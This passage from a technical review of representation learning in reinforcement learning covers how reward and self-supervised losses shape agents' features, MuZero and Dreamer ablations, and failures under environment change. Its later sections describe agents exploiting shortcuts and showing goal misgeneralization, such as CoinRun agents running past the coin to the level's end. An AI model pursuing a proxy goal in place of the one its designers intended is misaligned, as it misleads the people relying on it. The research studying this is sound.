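$$\left|\hat{Q}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\big(\varepsilon_r + w_{\max}\,\varepsilon_d\big)$$

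where $Q^\pi$ is the true action value under the current policy, $\varepsilon_r$ is the error in the predicted reward, $\varepsilon_d$ is the total error in the predicted next features, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight in the value head. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $w_{\max} = 1$, a reward error of 0.01 and a feature error of 0.02, the value error is at most 0.3. MR.Q itself relaxes these conditions and uses a nonlinear value network, so the bound motivates the method without guaranteeing its accuracy.

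The self-supervised predictions therefore target features already needed to estimate value. Their advantage is in optimisation, because they give the encoder a detailed error at every step, whereas value targets shift whenever the policy or the value network changes.

The next table shows how changing one part of MR.Q affected its average score. Scores are normalized by TD3's score for Gym locomotion, the maximum score for the control suite, and the human score for Atari.

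| Change to MR.Q | Gym locomotion | Control suite, body state | Control suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder on the value loss alone | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Let the self-prediction target change during the update | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Use squared error to predict reward | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |

Training MR.Q's representation with the value loss instead of the predictive losses lowered the average score on all four benchmarks, although the drop was small for control from images. MR.Q normally predicts a probability distribution over possible reward sizes. Replacing this with ordinary squared error lowered the Atari score as much as removing all the predictive losses. Both versions predicted the same reward, so the difference came from how the network learned to predict it.

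Letting the target change removes a safeguard against collapse. This lowered scores at least as much as removing the predictive losses did on three of the four benchmarks, and almost as much on the fourth. Collapse is a likely reason, but the test didn't measure the rank of the features. Even if collapse was the cause, the test would show only that self-prediction can cause collapse without a safeguard, not that MR.Q succeeds by preventing the collapse that a value loss can cause when reward is rare.

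### Do larger agents still benefit?

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger networks can learn good features from reward alone. It compared PPO with and without predictive losses at four network sizes on two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. PPO scored higher with the losses at every size. Without them, extra size brought little or no benefit, and some larger HalfCheetah agents did worse than smaller ones.

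In both tasks, the agent receives the state of its body directly, so the losses could not have helped by extracting hidden information from an image. The more natural explanation is that they improved optimisation.

The team also trained single agents on many tasks at once. They compared MR.Q with TD3, which received the observations and a written instruction without a separate encoder. MR.Q did better in three of the four task groups and about as well in the fourth. However, TD3 matched or beat Newt, a recent agent that learns a world model and plans with it, in all four groups. A well-tuned agent without predictive losses can therefore keep up with a more elaborate one that has them.

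Obando-Ceron and colleagues also present some evidence on collapse. They counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the features. In one group of tasks, the count was 89 for MR.Q and 21 for TD3. In another, it was 66 for MR.Q and 15 for TD3. TD3's critic also had many more inactive units and a higher value loss.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of the losses from that of the encoder, because TD3 had neither. The low number of directions also appears to be a property of TD3's raw input, which training cannot collapse. The inactive units are better evidence because they developed inside the critic during training, but the missing encoder could also have caused them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully understand why the losses help.

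### Why the score is a poor guide to grounding

Liu and colleagues built an agent that predicts both the next image and its own later features, and tested it on 28 control tasks with each auxiliary loss removed in turn. Every removal lowered the average score, but removing self-prediction lowered it more than removing the image loss. If better scores came from better grounding, the losses tied most closely to the observation should have helped most.

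Agents can also have nearly equal scores but very different features. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) tests robot controllers that learn to predict future features alongside their actions. Using DINOv2 instead of V-JEPA2 to supply the target features lowered success on a familiar benchmark by 1.0 percentage point, but the difference was 34.5 points on an altered version of it.

In the noisy control tasks, a self-supervised loss scores better when it removes facts about the background. An encoder earns a perfect denoising factor when the background has no effect on its features, so a vase in the background would count as noise. To test whether a self-supervised loss improves grounding in an agent that also learns from reward, researchers would have to train the agent with and without the loss and probe both versions for a fact irrelevant to the reward. Yarats and colleagues came close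 to this test, but the positions and speeds they recovered were ones the robot needed to run.

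## Should reward be allowed to change the agent's model of the world?

Researchers can also keep the self-supervised losses and stop reward from training the features. They have tried this mostly with agents that learn a world model and then plan or train inside it. MuZero trains its model only to predict reward, value and policy, while Dreamer trains its model on both observations and reward. In a third design, the model learns from observations alone, and a stop-gradient before the reward head keeps the reward loss from changing the model.

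### MuZero's model

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its encoder turns the current observation into features $z^0$. A dynamics network takes those features and an action, and predicts the reward and the next features, $z^1$. Repeating this step $K$ times predicts the results of a sequence of actions, and two heads compute a policy and a value from the features at each step. The loss, as Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) give it in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, is

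$$L_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(\hat\pi^k, \pi^k) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat v^k, v^k) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r^k, r^k)\Big]$$

The hats mark predictions, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when a prediction gives the target a low probability. None of the targets contains any part of an observation. The target $r^k$ is the reward the agent received, and $v^k$ is the return over the next few real steps plus an estimate of the return after that. The policy target $\pi^k$ comes from a tree search, in which MuZero uses the model to try out many sequences of actions, concentrating on those with high policy-head probabilities and value estimates.

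### Value equivalence

The theory behind this design holds that a model needs to be right only about what matters for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, make this precise with the Bellman operator, which computes one step of value prediction:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$, the next state is $s'$, and $v$ is any function that gives each state a number. A learned model has its own version of the operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

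$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\; v \in \mathcal{V}$$

In the corridor with the vase and the lamp, suppose a faulty model predicts that "go" repairs a broken vase. The robot is in cell 2 and the vase is broken. If $v$ gives the best possible values, the true result for "go" is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. The faulty model also gives 0.7, because cell 3 is worth 0.8 whether or not the vase is broken. But if $v$ is 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, the true result is −0.1 and the faulty model gives 0.9. When $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ include every policy and every function, only an exact model matches the true result in every case.

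Grimm and colleagues define *proper value equivalence*, which requires only that every policy in a set $\Pi$ have the same value in the model as in the environment. They prove that if this holds for all deterministic policies, planning with the model yields an optimal policy. They also prove that if part of the state has no effect on the value of any policy in $\Pi$, that part can behave in any way in the model. Under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

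Whether the model can leave out the vase depends on the policies in $\Pi$. Suppose $\Pi$ includes the policy of mending the vase whenever it is broken. Starting in cell 1 with a broken vase, the robot makes one repair, and its return is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A model in which repairs never last would predict four repairs and a return of −1.0, so it would fail the test. But MuZero learns from data that its own policies collect. If those policies' actions never depend on the vase, the data produce no prediction error that would train the model to track it. Random exploration doesn't help, because random actions don't depend on the vase either.

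### Unfamiliar policies

Trained MuZero models fall short of this theory. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three deterministic tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the gap between the real and the predicted rewards:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\, \hat r^k\right|$$

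For the agent's current policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy collecting their data. The error was also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate value estimates for the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

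He and colleagues then removed the policy head's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value head's estimates with simulated play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true rules of the environment. With the policy head's guidance restored, searching the learned model beat the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The guidance seems to help partly by steering the search towards action sequences that the model predicts well.

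These results don't show that training on reward causes the problem. Most learned models make larger errors on behaviour unlike their training data, and the experiments included no model trained on observations for comparison. He and colleagues suggest that losses with a richer signal might generalise better when data are scarce, but leave that to future work.

### Adding observations to MuZero

In 2021, Anand and colleagues added self-supervised losses to MuZero and trained it on 500 levels of each Procgen game. The table gives average scores on new levels, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

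| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

Learning the model improved the Q-learning agent by 0.09, even though the agent didn't plan with it. This fits He and colleagues' speculation that MuZero's model matters mainly because it helps the network represent values and policies, and less because it supports accurate planning.

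To see what the extra losses had changed, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw the screen from MuZero's features, using a stop-gradient so that training the decoder did not alter the features. In the game Chaser, the decoder could recover the player's exact position at the current step from ordinary MuZero's features, but not the player's position several steps later. When MuZero was trained with a reconstruction loss, the decoder could recover both. The comparison was visual and covered only two games. Still, the player's position affects reward, so ordinary MuZero had apparently failed to learn something its objective required. Anand and colleagues conclude that in complex environments it may be hard to learn even the task-relevant dynamics from reward alone.

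The benefit of self-supervision depended on variety in the training data, and it barely helped with only ten training levels. It also made little difference on new reward functions in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at unseen tasks without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. After training on ten tasks, the success rates were 26.5% and 25.0%, respectively.

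### Dreamer's image and reward gradients

Dreamer learns its model by reconstructing each observation and predicting the reward, then trains an actor and a critic on sequences the model imagines. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced the second version, DreamerV2. For one step, its model's loss is

$$L = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(\gamma_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

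where $h_t$ is a memory of earlier steps and $z_t$ is a set of features computed from that memory and the current image. The first three terms are the errors in predicting the image, the reward and whether the game continues. The last term measures how far the features differ from those the model would have predicted without seeing the image. The actor's and critic's losses never change the model, so reward reaches it mainly through the second term.

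Hafner and colleagues tested the image and reward terms on 55 Atari games by stopping each term's gradient in turn before it reached the features. A tie in the table means a difference of less than 5%. The average score is a share of the human world record, capped at 1 in each game.

| Gradient stopped | Games improved | Games worsened | Games tied | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
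| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |

DreamerV2 evidently needed images to learn its model, but its performance dropped little when reward could not change that model. The drop was larger on one measure, the plain average of scores relative to a human player, which fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games dominate that average. Reward may have had little effect partly because each image contributes errors at 4,096 pixels to the training loss, while the reward contributes a single error.

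Hafner and colleagues found that agents did better on some games when reward gradients did not shape their features. They suggest that features not trained on past rewards may generalise better to new situations, but they tested each agent on the game it had trained on, so the results don't confirm this.

Despite the image result, reward-derived losses can still train a world model. Without the image gradient, DreamerV2's features learn only from immediate rewards, game endings and the KL term. MuZero's features learn from values and policies as well as rewards, and MuZero plays Atari well, but it originally trained on 20 billion frames, a hundred times as many as DreamerV2.

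DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that reconstruction neglected the ball, which occupies a single pixel.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. The paper reports that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on the unsupervised part of the model's loss rather than on reward prediction. Training stops minimizing the KL losses once they are small enough, which prevents the model from learning features that are easy to predict but carry no information.

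### Reward matters more without pixels

*MuDreamer* (2024) drops reconstruction and instead predicts values and past actions. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) also removed the decoder, but trained the model to predict the encoder's features for the next image, with a stop-gradient on the target. They tested the agents on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, using a score that gives extra weight to rare achievements.

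| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients stopped | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP, without the KL terms | 6.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP, without next-feature prediction | 3.2% |

Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 was within the variation between runs, and its total reward was lower (9.8 against 11.7). Stopping the reward gradient cut Dreamer-CDP's score by about a fifth. Reward may have mattered more here than in DreamerV2 because self-prediction alone does not tie the features to the environment. But the benchmarks also differ (Crafter rather than Atari), so a fair test would also stop the reward gradient in DreamerV3 on Crafter. Next-feature prediction still mattered far more than reward.

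### A model built before the task

A stop-gradient prevents reward from changing the model directly, but reward still influences the policy, which determines what data the model is trained on. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) removed this influence too. Its agents explored using 24 different measures of curiosity, variety or control in place of a task reward. Separate heads learned the task from predicted rewards, but their gradients did not reach the model.

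On 25 body-control tasks with positions and speeds as input, several exploration methods matched agents that had trained on the task's reward from the start. On Craftax, a faster version of Crafter played from images, the best method reached only 51% of the reward-trained agent's score. The gap could come from the model, the data the agent collected, or both. Models trained with reconstruction generally did better in these tests than the two trained without it.

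Keller and colleagues then kept the model and the stored data, discarded the task heads and let the new task's reward change the model. After 500,000 further steps on Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8. However, the exploration had taken 5 million steps, so this approach saves experience overall only if the model is used for several tasks.

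### The same test without planning

TD7 has no planner and no imagined practice, which makes it a useful comparison. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, built it from TD3 by adding two encoders. The encoder $f$ turns the state into features, and $g$ combines those features with an action to predict the next features:

$$L(f,g) = \Big(g\big(f(s), a\big) - \mathrm{sg}\big(f(s')\big)\Big)^2$$

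The value and policy networks use these features, along with the original state, but their losses do not train the encoders. The table gives average returns over ten runs on five simulated bodies.

| Training of the encoders | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next features only | 17,123 | 3,361 | 5,718 | 8,605 | 7,381 |
| Next features and reward | 17,089 | 3,264 | 6,255 | 8,300 | 6,841 |
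| Next features and value loss | 15,775 | 1,779 | 4,882 | 6,604 | 5,880 |

In TD7, letting the value loss into the encoders lowered returns by about 23% on average, while reward prediction made almost no difference. As with MR.Q, a likely reason is that value targets shift during training, while rewards do not. In another variant, the encoders had to predict features that also depended on the agent's next action, and returns fell by about 21% even though that target contained no reward. The lower returns therefore seem to come more from an unstable target than from features narrowing to fit the task.

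TD7's isolated features were not sufficient by themselves. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the original state and action from the value network's input, average returns fell by about 10%. The features learned from the prediction loss apparently lacked some information useful for estimating value, or encoded it in a less convenient form.

### Capacity against reuse

The main argument for letting reward train the model is that no agent can represent the world in full, so it should use its limited capacity to model what affects its decisions. Grimm and colleagues make this argument and cite earlier results in which value-equivalent models outperformed conventional models of the same size. Reward could make a model keep details that an image loss might miss, such as the single-pixel pinball.

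The argument against letting reward change the model is that the model then suits only one task, and often only the agent's current behaviour. Anand and colleagues suspect that MuZero's features over-represented what mattered in its training tasks. A model trained on observations can be reused for a new reward without retraining from scratch, as one was in Craftax.

The experiments support training the model mainly on observations, with reward as a modest addition. DreamerV2 and Dreamer-CDP both nearly failed without their self-supervised losses, and both still worked when reward could not change the model. But neither test included a task where the model was too small to represent everything in its observations, which is where the capacity argument should be strongest.

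### Protecting a pretrained network

Engineers now build many robot controllers by training a vision-language model on robot data to produce actions. The model has already learned from images and text, much of it from the web, and training it for the task could damage the representations it already has.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at the robotics company Physical Intelligence in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their robots learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, without reward. A pretrained vision-language model, the *backbone*, processed the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the *action expert*, started from random weights and used the backbone's features to produce smooth movements.

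When the expert's error also trained the backbone, the robot followed instructions less well. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of trash instead. Freezing the backbone also failed, because its features did not contain enough information for control, and performance fell to 0% on some tasks.

The team's remedy, *knowledge insulation*, puts a stop-gradient where the expert reads from the backbone. The expert combines features by attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on how well items match. With insulation, its output is

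$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are vectors from the backbone and the expert, and $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the weights on them. The backbone's contribution to the weights passes through a stop-gradient as well. *FineART* (2026) uses the same method for a two-armed robot.

The robot task still changed the insulated backbone, because Driess and colleagues also trained it to predict the demonstrated actions as a sequence of discrete symbols, in the same way that it predicts words. They consider the stop-gradient sensible only with this extra training. The loss for this training resembled the backbone's original one, and its gradient did not pass through a randomly initialised network.

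The insulated robots followed instructions better and learned faster. On a table-clearing task, an earlier model that trained its backbone only through the expert needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. But robots without the stop-gradient could also follow instructions well when their training included ordinary image and text data. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and the earlier model scored 0.49, a difference within the margin of error.

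Later work has adopted the idea. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as a refinement applicable to several kinds of robot model. *LabVLA* (2026) reports that without insulation, a laboratory robot's backbone became worse at following instructions and recognising rare instruments. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) points out that Driess and colleagues never tested the stop-gradient without the discrete action symbols. It varies the two separately and reports that training on the symbols changes the effect of letting the expert's gradient into the backbone.

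### Reward training in language models

Language models provide more direct evidence about reward, because developers often train them with reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares models before and after this training with a *crosscoder*, a tool that describes the internal activity of two networks with one shared list of features. Each feature gets a score from 0 (only the original model uses it) to 1 (only the model trained with reinforcement learning uses it).

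After reinforcement learning, very few features had scores near either end of the scale. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, many features were new and a considerable number had almost disappeared. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the model's features less than supervised fine-tuning did.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) studied the connections between parts of language models. Reinforcement learning with PPO or the related method GRPO made information flow more redundant and more flexible. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects. These measurements describe how the networks pass information along, so they cannot show whether any particular fact was lost.

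The crosscoder results have a similar limit. A network could keep nearly all its features and still lose a specific fact, if that fact depended on the few it did not keep. The choice of tool also matters, because the usual methods for extracting features describe one fixed network and so cannot directly compare a model before and after training (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026).

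### Branwen's conjecture

The essayist Gwern Branwen has conjectured that how much reward-irrelevant knowledge a model keeps depends on its size and how it was made. In his view, a large pretrained model that learned to control a robot would probably keep most of its knowledge of the world, including what had no effect on reward. It would have spare capacity, and its earlier training on many tasks would favour keeping abilities available. *Distillation* trains a smaller network to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Branwen expects a small, specialised controller made this way to lack much more of the irrelevant knowledge.

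If Branwen is right, a safety method that works on the large model could fail on the small model distilled from it. For example, if the large model already represents whether a vase is broken, engineers could use that feature to add a rule against breaking vases. The distilled model might lack the feature even if it chose the same actions in training. Branwen's extreme example is a chess endgame database, which plays perfectly but contains no recognisable chess concepts.

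The language-model evidence mostly supports the first half of the conjecture. Most features survived reinforcement learning in the crosscoder study, and Allchin found that training Qwen2.5 models on reward did not remove information about the hidden state. But survival did not simply increase with model size. The crosscoder study's 7-billion-parameter model had more features with extreme scores than its 4-billion-parameter model. The two models come from different generations, so size may not be the cause.

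The robot experiments show the risk of relying on capacity alone, because the source of the gradient mattered as well as the size of the network. Driess and colleagues used a backbone with about 3 billion parameters, but training it through the action expert still made the robots worse at following instructions, which the task required. However, the robots were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and a model can fail at a task without having lost the underlying knowledge.

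None of these studies tests the second half, because none compares a large model with a smaller one distilled from it. The vase corridor suggests that the result would depend on what the small model has to copy. It could copy the large model's actions, or even its action values, without representing the vase. It would have to represent the vase only if it had to copy the large model's features, or outputs that depend on the vase. To test this directly, researchers could distil the same large model in each of these ways, probe each small model for the vase, and compare the results with those from an untrained network of the same size.

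## What happens when the environment changes?

Suppose the robot from the vase corridor moves to a building where broken glass can jam its wheels. The reward is still 1 for reaching the goal, but the vase's condition now affects whether the robot gets there. If the encoder gives intact and broken vases the same vector, the robot cannot reserve "go and mend" for broken vases.

### Blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses the term *blind spots* for situations that an agent handles wrongly because it cannot tell them apart from ones it met in training. In the paper's example, a car learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, a street with an ambulance looks the same to the car as one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the car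 would never meet an ambulance there.

Their method finds blind spots with feedback from an *oracle*, a person or program that perceives the full state. Let $\phi(s)$ be the agent's representation of the real state $s$, and $\pi(z)$ the action it takes when its representation is $z$. The oracle's verdict $A(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Then $z$ is a blind spot if

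$$\exists\, s \;\text{ such that }\; \phi(s) = z \;\text{ and }\; A\big(s, \pi(z)\big) = 1$$

One unacceptable action proves there is a blind spot, but acceptable actions are much weaker evidence that there is none. If an ambulance is present in 1% of the situations that the car can't distinguish, ten random checks will all miss it about 90% of the time.

The oracle can correct the agent while the agent acts, or demonstrate the task while the agent compares the oracle's actions with its own. Demonstrations are harder to interpret because two different actions may both be acceptable. The method therefore estimates how often each kind of label is wrong and uses those estimates to predict which situations are blind spots.

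A classifier then extends these judgements to situations the oracle has not covered. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent perceives. For example, a car with no feature for ambulances might still detect a vehicle's size and colour. The classifier gives each situation a probability of being a blind spot, and the agent asks for help wherever that probability exceeds a threshold.

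Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games. In a version of FlappyBird, the agent learned to fly a bird between pipes and earned a small bonus for flying high. In the changed game, some pipes were made of copper, and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near them. The agent's input did not include the pipes' material. The table gives results with an oracle that flagged only serious mistakes.

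| Feedback used to build the map | Average reward | How often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent never asks) | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of the agent's differing actions | −373 | 5% |
| None (agent always asks) | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because they covered the situations the agent's own policy led to. An expert flies low near copper pipes, so its demonstrations rarely include the dangerous heights. In the reviewed demonstrations, the oracle accepted the agent's early actions, so the agent did not ask for help there and ended up flying high.

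In both games, the agent's input never included the missing feature, so training on reward did not remove it. The formula also flags every unacceptable action, whatever its cause. An agent whose features encoded copper could make the same mistake if its policy had never learned to respond to copper.

### Recognition and decision regret

These two failures need different repairs, and Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to separate them. *Regret* is the gap between an agent's expected return and the best possible return. If $V(\phi, \pi)$ is the expected return with encoder $\phi$ and policy head $\pi$, the regret has two parts:

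$$R_{\text{rec}} = \max_{\phi',\pi'} V(\phi', \pi') - \max_{\pi'} V(\phi, \pi')$$

$$R_{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi'} V(\phi, \pi') - V(\phi, \pi)$$

*Decision regret* is the loss that a better head on the existing encoder could recover, and *recognition regret* is the loss that would remain even with the best possible head.

Suppose two robots learned in corridors where the dock was always on the left. In a new building, the dock is on the left when the walls are red and on the right when they are blue, and both colours are equally common. Each robot gets one try and scores 1 if it reaches the dock. Both keep turning left, so both average 0.5. One robot's encoder merges the two colours, so no head could do better, and its recognition regret is 0.5. The other robot's encoder separates them, so a new head could average 1, and its decision regret is 0.5. Because both robots behave the same way,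 we can't tell from their scores which failure occurred.

When an agent performs worse in a changed environment, retraining can show how much of the loss comes from its head and how much from its encoder. Researchers freeze the original encoder and train a new head on it in the new environment, then train a complete agent there from scratch. The new head's improvement over the original agent estimates the decision regret, which is the loss due to the original head. Any further improvement by the complete agent estimates the recognition regret, which is the loss due to the original encoder.

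Hüyük and colleagues link decision regret and recognition regret to two kinds of poor features. *Over-specific* features mainly cause decision regret. They include irrelevant details along with what the task needs, so a head may treat equivalent situations as unrelated. *Under-specific* features mainly cause recognition regret. They omit some of what the task needs, perhaps capturing only a cue that happened to predict success in training.

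The team demonstrated both kinds in a small maze, where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. The door could be in three places, and in training its colour depended on its location. In the test, the key and door were always grey. The team also used a version of Pong that always ran the same way, with a frame counter and decorative images added to the screen. An agent could play this version successfully by following only the counter.

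Filters controlled which parts of the image each agent saw. All the agents had little or no regret in training. The table shows their regret after a change in the environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

| Task and visible information | Change | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, full image | Grey key and door | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Maze, colours hidden | Grey key and door | 0.00 | 0.00 |
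| Maze, door position hidden | Grey key and door | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Pong, full image | New starting positions | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Pong, full image | New decorative images | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Pong, counter only | New starting positions | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Pong, counter only | New decorative images | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The Pong agent that saw the full image failed after both changes, but a new head on the same encoder did almost as well as an agent trained from scratch. The reward-trained encoder already captured nearly all the information the new head needed. A collapse in score therefore doesn't prove that the features fail to distinguish relevant states.

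The maze results varied widely between runs. The filters also caused the clearest recognition failures by hiding information from the encoder. The experiment shows that the measures can distinguish the two failures, but it doesn't show how often reward causes each one.

### Simplified Atari games

Agents can fail even when a change makes the game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of agent that play from pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for large-scale training. After the agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, the team changed the games with its HackAtari software, which overwrites values in the emulator's memory.

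The main comparison covered 17 games and about 30 variations, most of which were meant to be no harder for a person than the original games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of these changes, without retraining.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
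| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

IMPALA still averaged above the expert human level on the variations. But it lost more than half its score on ten of the 15 variations that the team also gave to people, and the other pixel-based agents generally did worse.

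About 130 people each played one game in the human comparison. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Average scores rose clearly on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more on Ms. Pac-Man, where the team suspects fatigue.

The comparison favours people in some respects. They played the variation last, after more practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were fixed. They were also not experts, so they had more room to improve. But these advantages can hardly explain why an agent that nearly always wins at Pong starts losing heavily when its opponent stands still.

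Blüml and colleagues attribute the failures to *shortcuts*, cues that work in training but not elsewhere. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Maps of the image areas that influence an agent's choice highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be tracking the ball. The shortcut becomes obvious only when the opponent behaves differently.

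An earlier study, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), helps rule out another explanation, that the changed games are too hard to learn. PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored −12.6 against the motionless opponent, but agents trained against that opponent scored 18.1. In Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, agents trained on the ordinary game scored 456, and agents trained on the changed maze scored 2,228.

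In Kangaroo, however, agents trained on the version without enemies also scored zero. In the original game, an agent can earn points by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, the agents apparently never found another source of reward, so the drop in Kangaroo is weak evidence of a problem with the features.

Retraining a whole agent also changes both the encoder and the head, so it does not show which one caused the failure. Pong agents may fail against the motionless opponent because their features encode the ball's height poorly, or because the head relies on the opponent's paddle instead. The earlier probes of a PPO agent's features in Pong cannot distinguish these explanations, because they scored close to guessing even though the agent won every point. Training a new head on the frozen encoder against the motionless opponent would be a more direct test.

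### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on many levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

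Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specifies. The reward was correct in every training level, but it did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end".

Agents sometimes pick up a moved coin only because it is in their path. In another test, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its successes are little evidence that it was looking for the coin.

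A little variety in training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents ran past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. The coin's position becomes a reward-relevant feature in its own right once it varies independently of the end of the level.

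### Did the network detect the coin?

If the encoder represented levels with and without a visible coin the same way, the agent would fail because it could not recognize the coin. The 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* gives some evidence against this. It examined a PPO agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and found a feature that responded to coins in the third of the network's five image layers. Tracing the predicted value back to parts of the image showed that coins raised the prediction, yet the same agent runs past coins in new places.

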